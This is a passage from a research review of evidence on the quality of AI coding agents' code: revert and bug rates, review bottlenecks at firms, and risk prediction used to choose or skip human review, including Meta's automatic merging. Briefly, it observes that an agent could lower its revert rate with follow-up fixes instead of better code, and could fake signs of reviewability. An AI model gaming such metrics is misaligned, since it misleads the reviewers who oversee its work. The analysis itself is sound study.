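Even a perfect count of reverts would miss some defects. Developers often repair a bug with a new commit and leave the rest of the change in place, or rewrite the code without mentioning a revert. They also revert sound changes, for example because a release has to wait. Reverts are easy to count, which makes them an attractive measure for a codebase that nobody can read, but nobody reverts a change because of a bug they haven't noticed. An agent could also lower its revert rate without writing better code, by always repairing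 its mistakes with a new commit.

Kraishan also measured churn, defined as the number of later commits to a change's main file per 100 lines in the change. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but Claude Code's median change was almost ten times as long. At the median lengths, these rates amount to nearly the same number of later commits per change, about 2.5 for Claude Code and 2.8 for people.

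### Conflicting results on security and bugs

Kraishan searched the lines added in pull requests for "security smells", patterns that often go with a vulnerability, such as a password written into the program. At least one appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 4.6% of people's (odds ratio 0.63, 95% interval 0.47 to 0.85). Most of the difference came from passwords and from commands that run text as code. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, which may be due to the length of its changes.

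A text search can find a password, but not a web page that fails to check who is requesting the page. It can also raise false alarms. An early version of Kraishan's search mistook ordinary import lines for a security hole, which inflated the count for that category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it. The result shows that agents made fewer of a few well-known mistakes in three programming languages, but it doesn't show that their code was safer.

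Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tracked every line that people and agents added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. Developers later changed or deleted agents' lines at about the same rate as people's, but they made these edits to correct something 46% more often. Agents' contributions also introduced more security weaknesses and more outside packages with known vulnerabilities.

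The two studies differ in almost every way that could affect their results. Xia and Miller used security scanners with much larger sets of rules, covered a later period, and identified agents by the signatures on commits. Their results are a good reason not to cite the 0.63 as evidence that agents write safer code. They also found that each additional 10 percentage points in the share of changes a project merged without review was associated with about a 6% higher burden of maintaining its agents' code. This agrees with the older finding of McIntosh and colleagues and has the same weakness, since projects that skip review may neglect other things.

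The 46% figure is less certain than it looks. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) repeated five published analyses on one set of 854,139 lines and could alter each result by changing a single choice of method. Xia and Miller's result on corrective work depended on the method for deciding whether a later commit was a correction. Rules that look for keywords in commit messages agreed poorly with human judgments, while language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Xia and Miller used keyword rules first and a language model for unclear cases. The dispute is unresolved because their check of 100 commits showed excellent agreement with a human.

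Rahman and colleagues also tested whether developers modify Devin's code sooner than human code. They found this in only 3 of 22 comparisons across repositories, no more than chance would produce, after accounting for the fact that one commit that reorganises a file can change thousands of lines at once. When they treated each line as independent evidence, the count was 15 of 22. For the other agents, mostly Copilot, the code tended to last longer than human code under nearly every method.

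Long survival is hard to interpret, though. Developers leave code alone when it works, but also when nobody uses it or when nobody understands it well enough to change it. The last reason would be a bad sign in a codebase that nobody has read.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, tried to count bugs directly by comparing 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones from Python projects. They divided each repository's time with agents into four periods and took equal numbers of agent and human pull requests from each repository and period, without pairing them one to one. They then used the SZZ algorithm to trace later bug fixes back to these pull requests. In every period, a smaller share of agent pull requests than human ones had introduced a bug, but the difference was statistically significant only in the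 last period, and very small even then.

The study used the version of SZZ with a precision of 0.39, and errors on that scale can hide a real difference. Suppose 10% of human changes and 15% of agent changes introduce a bug. If SZZ catches 67% of the bug-introducing changes in both groups, and wrongly flags other changes in both groups at the rate that gives a precision of 0.39 for the human group, it reports about 17% for humans and 20% for agents. The agents' rate is one half higher than the human rate, but SZZ reports it as only about one sixth higher. The study is decent evidence against a very large gap in either direction, but not against a moderate one.

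Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also found that agents' changes became less likely to introduce bugs over time, and suggest that the agents improved or that teams learned to use them. Another possible explanation is that users had had less time to find the bugs in the later changes.

### Why the results differ by agent

The agents in the table of revert rates did different work in different circumstances, so the rates don't reliably rank the models. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, a maintainer assigns Copilot a reported issue and Copilot then opens a pull request, while Devin can explore a codebase and select tasks itself. A narrow task that someone has already written down is easier to get right than one the agent has to find for itself.

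The size of the changes explains some of the remaining differences between agents. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran a code quality tool on 1,210 merged bug fixes by the five agents. The number of problems differed between agents, but the differences largely disappeared when problems were counted per line changed.

Another likely cause is that developers discard some agent-written changes before opening a pull request. Farrag notes that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, whereas Codex and Claude Code, and usually Cursor, open them under the developer's name. Developers who put their own name on a change may well have read it first and thrown away earlier attempts. The merge rates fit this explanation. In Kraishan's table, the three agents that work under developers' names have the highest rates of the five. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, who count only closed pull requests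 and adjust for differences between repositories, find the same pattern, with rates from 84% for Claude Code to 43% for Devin.

This private reading would also help explain why so many of Codex's pull requests have no comments. A developer who has already checked the code has little reason to comment on their own pull request. Codex's low revert rate is also harder to interpret, because it may reflect the model, the developer's checking, or both.

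### From these repositories to an agent-written codebase

The post-merge figures cover only changes that someone accepted. Projects merged 54% of Devin's pull requests and 76% of people's, so Devin's merged changes had passed a stricter filter, but they were still reverted somewhat more often. A team that merges nearly everything its agents write loses that filter and should expect worse results than these studies report, at least from the same agents.

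The work was also easier than building a large system. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents mostly did repetitive, well-defined jobs, most commonly documentation, dependency updates and tests. Kraishan suggests that people may have given agents bounded tasks and kept the hard problems for themselves, which would make the agents look better by comparison.

AIDev's agents are from before August 2025, and coding models have improved greatly since. People have probably also given the newer models harder work, so the rate of bugs per change could have risen or fallen. Xia and Miller's less favourable results are more recent, with data running to May 2026, but they also cover a year in which the agents changed quickly.

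The projects are a poor model of a million-line codebase written by agents. Agents made an average of 170 out of 2,273 commits, or about 7%, in the repositories Xia and Miller studied. People had written most of the surrounding code and could notice when an agent's change didn't fit. Xia and Miller also excluded 17 very large projects because their line-by-line tracking and security scans could not handle the size.

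## Company data and surveys on whether review keeps up

Companies pay people to review code, and they keep records that public repositories lack, such as which tasks a team finished and when it began using an AI tool. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses such records to compare companies before and after they adopted coding agents. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. They combine GitHub activity with staff records, calendars, use of AI tools, and tasks from Jira, a program where teams list tasks as "issues" and mark them as resolved.

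Chen and Stratton have revised the paper since January 2026, and its results have changed. The August version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms up to March 2026. The November version covers 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). The August figures for review cited here come from Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica.

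| After a firm adopts coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% (to merge) | +56.1% (to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Jira issues resolved | no significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |

In both versions, code grew much faster than finished work. The August estimates ruled out a rise in resolved issues of more than 12%, and the November estimate is slightly above that limit. The estimate may be higher because newer agents helped firms finish more or because the set of firms was different. Chen and Stratton also checked whether issues had come to require more work, which would make the count misleading. They used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer and found no change in the average.

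Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Together, three generations of AI tools increased commits by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by only 30%. The increase in releases is still substantial, and review may not explain all of the gap between commits and releases, since many GitHub projects have only one developer.

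### How adoption dates identify an effect

Review might have slowed at these firms even without agents, so comparing review times before and after adoption isn't enough. Suppose reviews take an average of 20 hours at two firms. One adopts agents in March, and by September its reviews take 30 hours. The other hasn't adopted them yet, and its reviews take 24 hours, perhaps because both firms cut staff that summer. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second firm's 4-hour rise from the first firm's 10-hour rise and attributes the remaining 6 hours to adoption. Chen and Stratton use this method on firms that adopted at many times, so late adopters can serve as a comparison for early ones.

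The calculation is right only if the two firms would have changed in similar ways without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because buying software involves security checks, legal approval and small trials, and the time these take has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. But a firm might hurry the purchase because it is about to build a large new product. It would then have more code to review even without agents, and the estimate would wrongly include that extra work in the agents' effect.

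Code can also wait longer for review because a company changes its approval rules. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company had begun to require senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version, the only person allowed to approve changes on the engineer's project could look at the engineer's work about once a week. If adopting agents led to the rule, the longer wait is an effect of adoption, but it doesn't show that an agent's code takes longer to read.

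The firms are also unusual in paying to have their engineering work measured, and Woodruff suspects they are more disciplined than most. Jellyfish supplied the data but, according to the paper, reviewed the manuscript only to check that it disclosed nothing proprietary. Stripe, a Harvard programme and Schmidt Sciences funded the study.

The estimates average over everyone at a firm, including people who rarely use agents, so they describe companies where agents do some of the work. The effects could be much larger on a team whose agents write everything.

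### Why queues grow faster than the work

Part of the added review time is waiting. In the November version, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer once they began. Only the second increase could reflect more careful reading, and it may include time spent waiting for the author to make corrections.

Queues can lengthen sharply when reviewers are already busy. In the simplest mathematical model, changes arrive at random, one reviewer handles them in turn, and the time each review takes also varies at random. The average time from submission to approval is then 1/(c − a) days, where c is the number of changes the reviewer can handle in a day and a is the number that arrive. With a capacity of ten a day:

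| Changes arriving per day | Average time to approval |
|---|---|
| 6 | a quarter of a day |
| 8 | half a day |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |

If a reviewer can handle ten changes a day, an increase from six arriving each day to nine adds 50% more work but quadruples the average time a change takes to get through review. At ten or more a day, the queue grows without limit. Harder changes have a similar effect because they reduce the reviewer's capacity. If eight arrive each day and capacity falls from ten to nine, the average time doubles from half a day to a day.

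*Queue & AI* (2026) describes how missed defects can add to the review queue. In its imagined company, the first report after it adopts AI shows more code and more completed tasks. A second report six months later shows longer review queues and more bug fixes, which also need review.

Real firms can move people to review, and these firms did. Woodruff reports Chen and Stratton's estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Lines of code rose by 44%, so if the estimates for review and code are right, each line took about as much review labour after adoption as before. A firm can absorb a 44% increase this way, but if its agents wrote ten times as much code, it would need about ten times as much review labour at that rate.

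Hiring may not help much either, because reviewers need to know the code. People who were already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the November data. New employees need time to become familiar with it, and if agents wrote the codebase from the start, there may be no one who is.

### What slower review says about quality

After firms adopted agents, the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes rose by 12 percentage points from a baseline of 13%, according to Pipeline Mag. Together with the 23% rise in pull requests, this accounts for much of the extra work. At a firm with 100 pull requests before adoption, reviewers would have requested changes on 13. After adoption, the firm would have 123 pull requests, and reviewers would request changes on about 31. That is 18 more pull requests to correct and only 5 more that need no correction. The calculation is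 rough because it applies average changes across firms to one imaginary firm.

Pipeline Mag attributes the increase to worse drafts, because the average pull request had not become larger. But reviewers could also have become stricter. Most practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* said they trusted AI-written changes less at first. Reviewers who act on that distrust will send back more of an agent's pull requests even when the code is as good as a person's. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having reviewers judge old and new changes without knowing who wrote them.

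The 35% rise in comments per pull request is also ambiguous because it may include comments from AI reviewers, which wrote 23.3% of all review comments at these firms by March 2026. If it does, and there were few AI comments before adoption, people's own comments rose by only about 4%. Some of those may be instructions to an agent, as many human comments in public repositories were.

Bug reports are closer to what a company cares about, and in the November data the number per developer did not change significantly after adoption. A few days earlier, Woodruff had argued that most teams using AI approve changes without really reading them and ship software that breaks more often. He withdrew the claim about approvals after reading the paper. He now thinks reviewers are catching bad code and sending it back, which would explain why so much extra code produced so little extra software.

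That interpretation is reasonable, but the data don't establish it. Jira bug reports can range from a misaligned button to the loss of a customer's records, and the paper has no data on production incidents. Developers may also have written more tests or replaced working code, which adds lines without resolving more issues. Jellyfish suggested several such explanations when it described a preliminary version of the study, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. It also reported that pull requests were moving through the process faster, the opposite of the later result. Whether review slows down may depend on which tools people use and how much of the work they hand over.

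Time to approval would be a poor target for managers because it would fall whether companies shortened review with smaller changes and better tests or by approving more changes automatically. Companies have a strong reason to shorten review. In Chen and Stratton's projections, as Woodruff reports them, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace and 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding does.

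### Silent approvals in a vendor's data

Companies that sell review tools publish many figures about the decline of review, often without enough detail to check them. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) does describe its method. Reviewsaur, which sells a tool that quizzes people on changes before they approve them, analysed 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 repositories and compared the same repositories in 2019, 2022 and 2026.

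It found that 62% of approvals contained no words. In the same repositories, this share had risen by 8.5 percentage points since 2022, after staying flat from 2019 to 2022. The typical pull request grew from 85 lines to 124. About 4% of merged pull requests had a request for changes, compared with the 13% baseline at Jellyfish's customers.

The flat period before 2022 makes a long-standing trend a less likely explanation. But Reviewsaur doesn't compare repositories that adopted AI with repositories that hadn't, whereas Chen and Stratton make that comparison for firms, so other changes after 2022 could have contributed. Reviewsaur's summary that most code review is "a click, not a read" also goes further than the evidence, because people can read a change carefully and have nothing to say about it. It found 509 approvals that came faster than anyone could have read the diff, about one for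 every 150 pull requests in the study. That count misses people who waited an hour and then approved without reading, so the share of unread approvals remains unknown.

### What reviewers say they need before they start

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries how they decide which changes to spend time on when they can't review everything. *Plausible Is Not Enough* has the same lead authors and a survey sample of the same size and spread, so the two papers probably draw on the same respondents and shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

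Respondents said they would put effort into an AI-written pull request if it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, and evidence beyond the automatic checks that it worked. They also wanted a person to answer their questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge. Without these, they were more likely to postpone the review, pass it to someone else or reject the change, but they did not reject changes simply because an AI had written them. When a newcomer submitted an AI-written change, they gave more weight to how that person took part in the review than to reputation alone.

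Rahman and colleagues distinguish a correct change from a reviewable one. In the shop example, an agent might submit a correct cache but not explain how long it keeps prices or how it was tested, so the reviewer has to work this out. The researchers call this extra work "reviewability debt", because the change's author saved time by leaving it to someone else.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes, who found policies on AI in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required a person to be involved and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

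An agent can meet several of the respondents' conditions without improving the code. It can write a plausible reason for the change, add tests and answer questions within seconds. These signs used to suggest that a person had spent time thinking about the change, but they are weaker evidence now that they take almost no effort to produce. A promise to maintain the code is harder to fake, but a reviewer can't check when merging the change whether anyone will keep it.

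### Stated belief and recorded behaviour

Practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* say they are stricter with AI-written code. This fits the company data reasonably well, since Chen and Stratton found more requests for changes after firms adopted agents. But they measured whole firms and didn't compare how the same reviewer treats AI-written and human-written code.

People's claims about how they review fit other records less well. Reviewsaur found that a third of pull requests in team repositories merged without any approval, and the reviewers studied in *Habituation at the Gate* approved more of agents' changes as they gained experience. Perhaps people describe how they would review a change that worries them, but most changes don't worry them enough to make them review that carefully.

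About 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's August data used AI review tools in some form by March 2026, but AI took part in reviewing only 10.8% of pull requests.

People therefore still do most of the reviewing, but the figure of 82.8% for reviews by people familiar with the code may overstate how well reviewers understand it. Jellyfish can infer familiarity only from recorded activity. If that includes approving earlier changes, someone who has approved a dozen of an agent's pull requests without understanding them would count as familiar.

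## Can risk prediction choose what people should read?

A team with time to read only a fifth of its code would like to read the fifth that contains most of the bugs. Defect prediction software tries to find it by comparing past changes that caused bugs with those that didn't, then using the differences to estimate how risky each new change is.

Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes of equal size, and 50 are defective. If people read 200 changes at random, about 10 will be defective. If they read the 200 that a fairly good predictor ranks as riskiest, 30 might be. The other 20 defective changes are among the 800 that nobody reads, so 2.5% of the unread changes are defective, compared with 5% of all changes. If agents submitted a million lines as 42,000 small changes, at the same rates, a team could spend 500 hours reading the riskiest fifth and leave 840 defective changes unread.

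These figures assume that reviewers notice every defect in what they read. Reviewers in Baum and colleagues' experiment found between 35% and 59% of the defects. At those rates, the team would find 11 to 18 of the 50 defects by reading the riskiest changes and 4 to 6 by reading at random. Prediction roughly triples the number of defects found, but the team would miss most of them either way.

### How a predictor learns from past changes

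The program first needs past changes labeled by whether they introduced a bug. Researchers usually get these labels from SZZ, the error-prone method of tracing bug fixes back to earlier commits. Some companies have better records. At Meta, for example, experts review every serious production incident (called a SEV) and identify the change that triggered it.

Careless labelling can greatly overstate how often agent-written code needs fixing. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days. For 22.9% of them, a later pull request described as a fix edited at least one of the same files. When human annotators and a language model checked whether the later change repaired the earlier one, the share fell to 4.5%. If a predictor were trained on labels from the simpler rule, most of its examples of faulty code would be wrong.

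The next step is to describe each change with numbers called features. A widely used set by Kamei and colleagues has 14 features, which *Raise or Check?* (2026) sorts into five groups: how widely the change is spread, its size, its purpose, the history of its files and the developer's experience. The shop's cache change might touch two files, add 40 lines, not be a bug fix, edit a file that three people have changed before, and come from someone who has made 200 earlier changes.

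Earlier predictors scored whole components of a program. *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (Nagappan and Ball, 2005) used churn, the amount of code changed over time, to predict which components of Windows Server 2003 would have the most defects per line. The raw number of changed lines predicted this poorly, but relative measures, such as changed lines as a share of a component's size, separated fault-prone components from the rest with 89% accuracy.

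A fitting procedure then decides how much weight each feature gets. In logistic regression, a common method, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where p is the probability that the change is defective, each x is a feature and each b is a weight chosen to match the labelled history. In effect, each feature multiplies the odds. If a typical change has odds of 1 in 600 of causing an incident, a past incident in the same file doubles them and an unusually large edit triples them, a change with both has odds of 6 in 600, or about 1%.

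Logistic regression doesn't take the code itself as input, so it can give a high score to a new comment in a file that once caused an outage. A language model can take the change itself as input. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, trained one on past changes at Meta to output 1 for changes that caused a serious incident and 0 for the others. The risk score is the probability the model assigns to 1. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a similar model that also highlights the parts of the change that most influenced its output, as a rough guide to where people should look. The paper uses highlights instead of written explanations because a model's explanations can be made up.

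The last step is to test the predictor on changes made after the ones it learned from, because in practice it would have to assess new changes. Abreu and colleagues trained theirs on changes from January 2022 to May 2023 and tested it on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, of which 305 had caused serious incidents.

| Share of changes flagged | Incidents caught at random | Logistic regression | Trained language model |
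|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

When the language model flags 5% of changes, it does about five times better than chance. But that 5% is about 9,000 changes, and only 80 of them caused an incident, so people would have to examine about 113 flagged changes to find each one that caused an incident. Precision is this low because serious incidents are rare. Some of the other flagged changes probably had smaller bugs that the test didn't count.

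A low score is more informative here. About one in 2,600 changes in the lower-scoring half caused an incident, compared with one in 600 of all changes.

### Counting lines rather than changes

The riskiest 5% of changes can contain more than 5% of the code, because large changes have more places for a bug and predictors tend to rank them as risky. Suppose the 200 riskiest changes have 100 lines each and the other 800 have 25. The riskiest fifth of the changes then contains half of all the lines. If it also contains 60% of the defective changes, the predictor is barely better than random selection, which would include about 50% of them for the same amount of reading.

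A fairer test counts the defects caught for a fixed amount of reading. Kamei and colleagues did this in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (2013), on six open-source and five commercial projects. With 20% of the effort needed to inspect every change, their method found 35% of the changes that introduced defects. That is less than twice what random reading would find. Meta published percentages of changes without the number of lines people would have to read, so its figures may overstate the saving.

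Size alone can also account for most of a predictor's accuracy. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used 33,707 agent pull requests to predict which would receive the most comments and reviews. It measured success by AUC, here the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen high-effort pull request above a randomly chosen other one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

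On later pull requests, the full model scored 0.96 and the number of changed lines alone scored 0.93. On repositories the model had not seen, the full model fell to 0.83 and size alone to 0.65. Size may therefore work well within familiar projects partly because it indicates which project a change belongs to.

Reading the top 20% of pull requests by the full model's ranking would have covered 69% of the high-effort ones. This helps a maintainer plan the day, but the number of comments on a change doesn't reliably indicate whether it is defective. In a codebase that nobody reviews, the model would also have no comments to learn from.

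### What a random sample can show

Reviewers find more defects per hour by reading the changes a predictor ranks as worst than by reading changes at random. But those changes are likely to be worse than average, so a random sample is better for estimating the quality of the whole codebase.

Suppose a codebase has 50,000 functions of 20 lines each, or a million lines. A team reads 300 functions chosen at random and finds no defects. If a share p of all the functions were defective, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the functions are defective, which could still be about 500 functions.

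The reading takes 15 hours at 400 lines an hour, which is little time for a statement about a million lines. To lower the limit to 50 defective functions, the team would need to read about 3,000 functions and find nothing wrong, which takes 150 hours. The size of the codebase hardly affects the percentage limit, so a sample of 300 functions would still give a limit of nearly 1% for ten million lines, though 1% would then be ten times as many functions.

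The upper limit on the defect rate is too low if reviewers miss defects. If they notice only 35% of defects, a clean sample of 300 functions is consistent with about 2.9% of all functions being defective, or more than 1,400 of the 50,000. The limit also doesn't measure how serious the defects are. Five hundred slightly wrong error messages might be tolerable, but one function that charges every customer twice would not be. If only one function does this, a sample of 300 has a 0.6% chance of including it.

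Reading changes at random is also a good way to check a predictor. In the example with 1,000 changes, a random 300 of the 800 low-scoring ones should contain seven or eight defects. If reviewers find 20, low scores are weak evidence of safety on that codebase. Without such a check, the predictor's errors can reinforce themselves, because people who read only high-scoring changes will miss many of the defects in the rest. The next version of the predictor will then learn from those defective changes as examples of safe code.

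### What happens when people see the scores

A predictor can rank changes well without affecting how people work. *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (2013) describes a trial at Google by Lewis, Lin and colleagues, in which the company's review tool marked files that had needed many recent bug fixes. The researchers found no clear change in developers' behaviour, measured by the length of reviews and the number of comments. One likely reason is that the warning didn't give developers anything specific to do, since a file can have a bad history without having an obvious fault to fix today.

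Meta has used its risk scores more directly, to decide which code changes to block. It used to freeze most changes during periods such as Black Friday, when many engineers were away and a fault would affect many users. It first let the release team choose the exceptions, then had experts list the sensitive parts of the code, and later used risk scores to block only the riskiest changes. According to Meta (2025), the scores have helped it eliminate major freezes.

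The company has also run a randomised trial of extra review for risky changes, which Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe. For five weeks, the trial covered the riskiest 5% of changes, 15,794 in all, with about half assigned to a new procedure. The procedure added a recommended reviewer and warned the author if they tried to merge without approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended one. The author could override the warning by giving a reason, or resolve it by adding a way to turn the new code off quickly.

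Changes under this procedure received 6% more comments, and their authors abandoned them 13% more often. The final version fell below the high-risk threshold 9.6% more often. The time from publication to merging or abandonment rose by only 0.45%. Unlike Google's trial, this one changed people's behavior, perhaps because the procedure named a person to ask and required some response.

We don't know whether the warning prevented incidents. Paraspatki and colleagues treat the lower risk scores as evidence of lower risk, but code authors knew that the score had triggered the warning. Some probably made their code safer, and others may have found edits that lowered the score without making the code safer.

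The trial was probably also too small to settle the question. If flagged changes caused incidents at the same rate as the trained language model's riskiest 5% of changes in 2023, each half of the trial would have about 70 incidents. A reduction of less than about a third would then be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Letting low-risk changes skip human review

Teams can also use risk scores to decide which changes people won't read. Anthropic's Claude Code team sorts changes into risk tiers, and Meta has published results from a system that merges some low-risk changes without human review.

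*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains why the company wanted to automate review of low-risk changes. Over a year, significant lines of code per human-merged change grew by 105.9%, and changes per developer grew by 51%. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer was merging about three times as much code as a year earlier. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in changes to coding agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

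The system, called RADAR, first excludes certain kinds of code, such as code covered by financial reporting rules. For most of the rest, it compares the risk score with a threshold and has a language model look for bugs and risky edits. A change must also pass automatic tests and other checks. If it fails any stage, it goes to a person. The thresholds are stricter for human authors than for some approved automatic jobs. By default, a human author's change must be among the safest 5%, while changes from those jobs can qualify if they are in the safest half.

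RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The merged changes led to production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes and were reverted at one-third the rate. The company could therefore merge many selected changes with few recorded problems. But RADAR was designed to select changes that were unlikely to cause trouble, so these lower rates don't show that it reviews code better than people do.

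The risk score alone could account for a good part of the difference. In the 2023 test, the safer half of changes had about one-eighth the incident rate of the riskier half, with no automatic reviewer involved. RADAR also handles routine jobs such as deleting unused code. Some rewrites by fixed programs skip the risk score because engineers have approved the programs themselves.

The way Adams and colleagues count changes may also make the results look better. They divide incidents and reverts by all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't merge. If none of those were merged later, the incident rate per merged change would still be far lower than the rate for other changes, at about 1/31 of it, but the revert rate would be about half, which is much less impressive.

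A fair test would be to randomly send some changes that pass all of RADAR's checks to human reviewers anyway. Adams and colleagues did not do this. A footnote seems to mean that experts examined the incidents and thought a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, but that is a judgment in hindsight.

The paper also examines what happened when Meta relaxed the threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.3% of eligible changes, and incident and revert rates stayed low. Adams and colleagues don't report the earlier approval rate or test the difference statistically, and Meta was altering other parts of the system at the same time. In one part of the company, the threshold for automatic jobs is so loose that the language model's review does nearly all the screening. The results therefore don't measure how much the risk score contributes.

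A threshold based on ranking has another weakness when agents write most of the code, because it accepts the same share of changes however risky they are overall. If every change became twice as likely to cause an incident, the ranking would stay the same and the safest half would still qualify. A company would need to track the actual incident rate, or read a random sample of approved changes, to notice that risk had risen.

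### Code with no authors and no history

Most of these predictors learned from companies or projects with many developers and years of records. If one AI model has written an entire codebase in three weeks, several of the usual features carry little or no information:

| Feature | What happens to it in a new, agent-written codebase |
|---|---|
| Author's experience | Nearly the same for every change |
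| Number of people who edited the file | One, or zero |
| Past incidents in the file | None yet, even in dangerous files |
| Churn | High nearly everywhere, and partly a record of discarded experiments |
| Size of the change | Still measurable, but depends on how the agent divides its work |
| Complexity and importance of the code | Still measurable |

Churn is the most doubtful of these. *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that researchers have traditionally associated it with defects, but agents make it easy to write exploratory code and throw it away. A file that an agent has rewritten eight times may be the most fragile part of the program, or the agent may have tried eight designs before finding a good one.

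One approach predicts risk from the code change alone. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes such a predictor at Amazon's Prime Video, where a fault during a live football match can affect millions of viewers. It uses 28 features, including the amount of code changed, the complexity of the code and violations of style rules, but no information about authors or past incidents. On 2,980 changes, 149 of which had caused incidents, it had a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.788, which means it would flag about 127 changes (4%) and catch 117 of the 149.

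This is much better than Meta's result of 26% for the riskiest 5%, but there is reason to doubt that the model would do as well in practice. Kurup and colleagues divided the changes into ten groups, and repeatedly trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth. They don't report ordering the groups by time, so the model may have learned from changes made after the ones it predicted. The risky changes also came from only about 100 code reviews, so closely related changes could be in both the training and test groups. A test on incidents that happened after the training data was collected would be more convincing.

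Kurup and colleagues found that features describing the code's structure were more useful than those describing how much had changed. On their own, the structural features scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and the amount of change scored 0.57. They conclude that complexity matters more than volume. But the structural group includes the number of lines in the file, so size may explain part of that group's score.

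Even a predictor that uses no history when it scores a change needs old incidents for training, and a new codebase has none. The team could train it on another project, but Kurup and colleagues trained and tested within each dataset separately, so their results don't show whether that would work. Other evidence is mixed. When Meta's trained language model was applied to another part of the company, the 5% of changes it rated riskiest accounted for 21.9% of incidents, only slightly less than in the part where it was trained. But the two parts share tools and working practices. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) tested two models that look for security holes, and their accuracy fell by more than 35 percentage points on unfamiliar code. Moving to a different project did the most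 harm.

Predictors also become less accurate over time. McIntosh and Kamei's *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?* (2018) studied two large open-source projects, Qt and OpenStack, and found that predictors lost much of their accuracy within a year of training. The features that best identified risky changes also varied over time. Those projects had human developers, whose habits change gradually, but a team can replace its coding agent in an afternoon, and the new one may make different mistakes.

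### Tests on agents' changes

No published study appears to have tested a defect predictor on a large codebase written entirely by agents. The closest studies use agents' contributions to existing projects, and most of them test predictions of something other than defects.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) predicted which files that agents had worked on would change again later. It tested each model on repositories that were not in its training data. A model that used only a file's size and number of recent changes had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for models that used the words in the code. Predicting which lines would change was less successful. Of the lines the model ranked in the top 10% of each file, 36.7% changed later, compared with 30.1% of lines chosen at random. Choosing the longest lines did better, at 39.7%.

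This is some evidence that size and recent history still predict what happens to agents' work in established projects. It doesn't show that they predict bugs, because developers later modified about 80% of the files, often to improve them or add features.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues came closer to predicting defects by comparing agent pull requests that later needed a verified fix with those that didn't. Four signals visible at the time of the merge were almost the same in both groups. Within a single repository, though, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Many commits may mean that the task was hard or that the agent's first attempts failed, and a team could record both even in a new codebase.

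*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) had more success predicting whether a project would merge a pull request. It reached an F1 above 0.95 using information available when the pull request opened. The length and structure of the description were among the most useful features, but an agent can easily write a longer description. Such a model also learns what maintainers accept, which may include changes they should have rejected.

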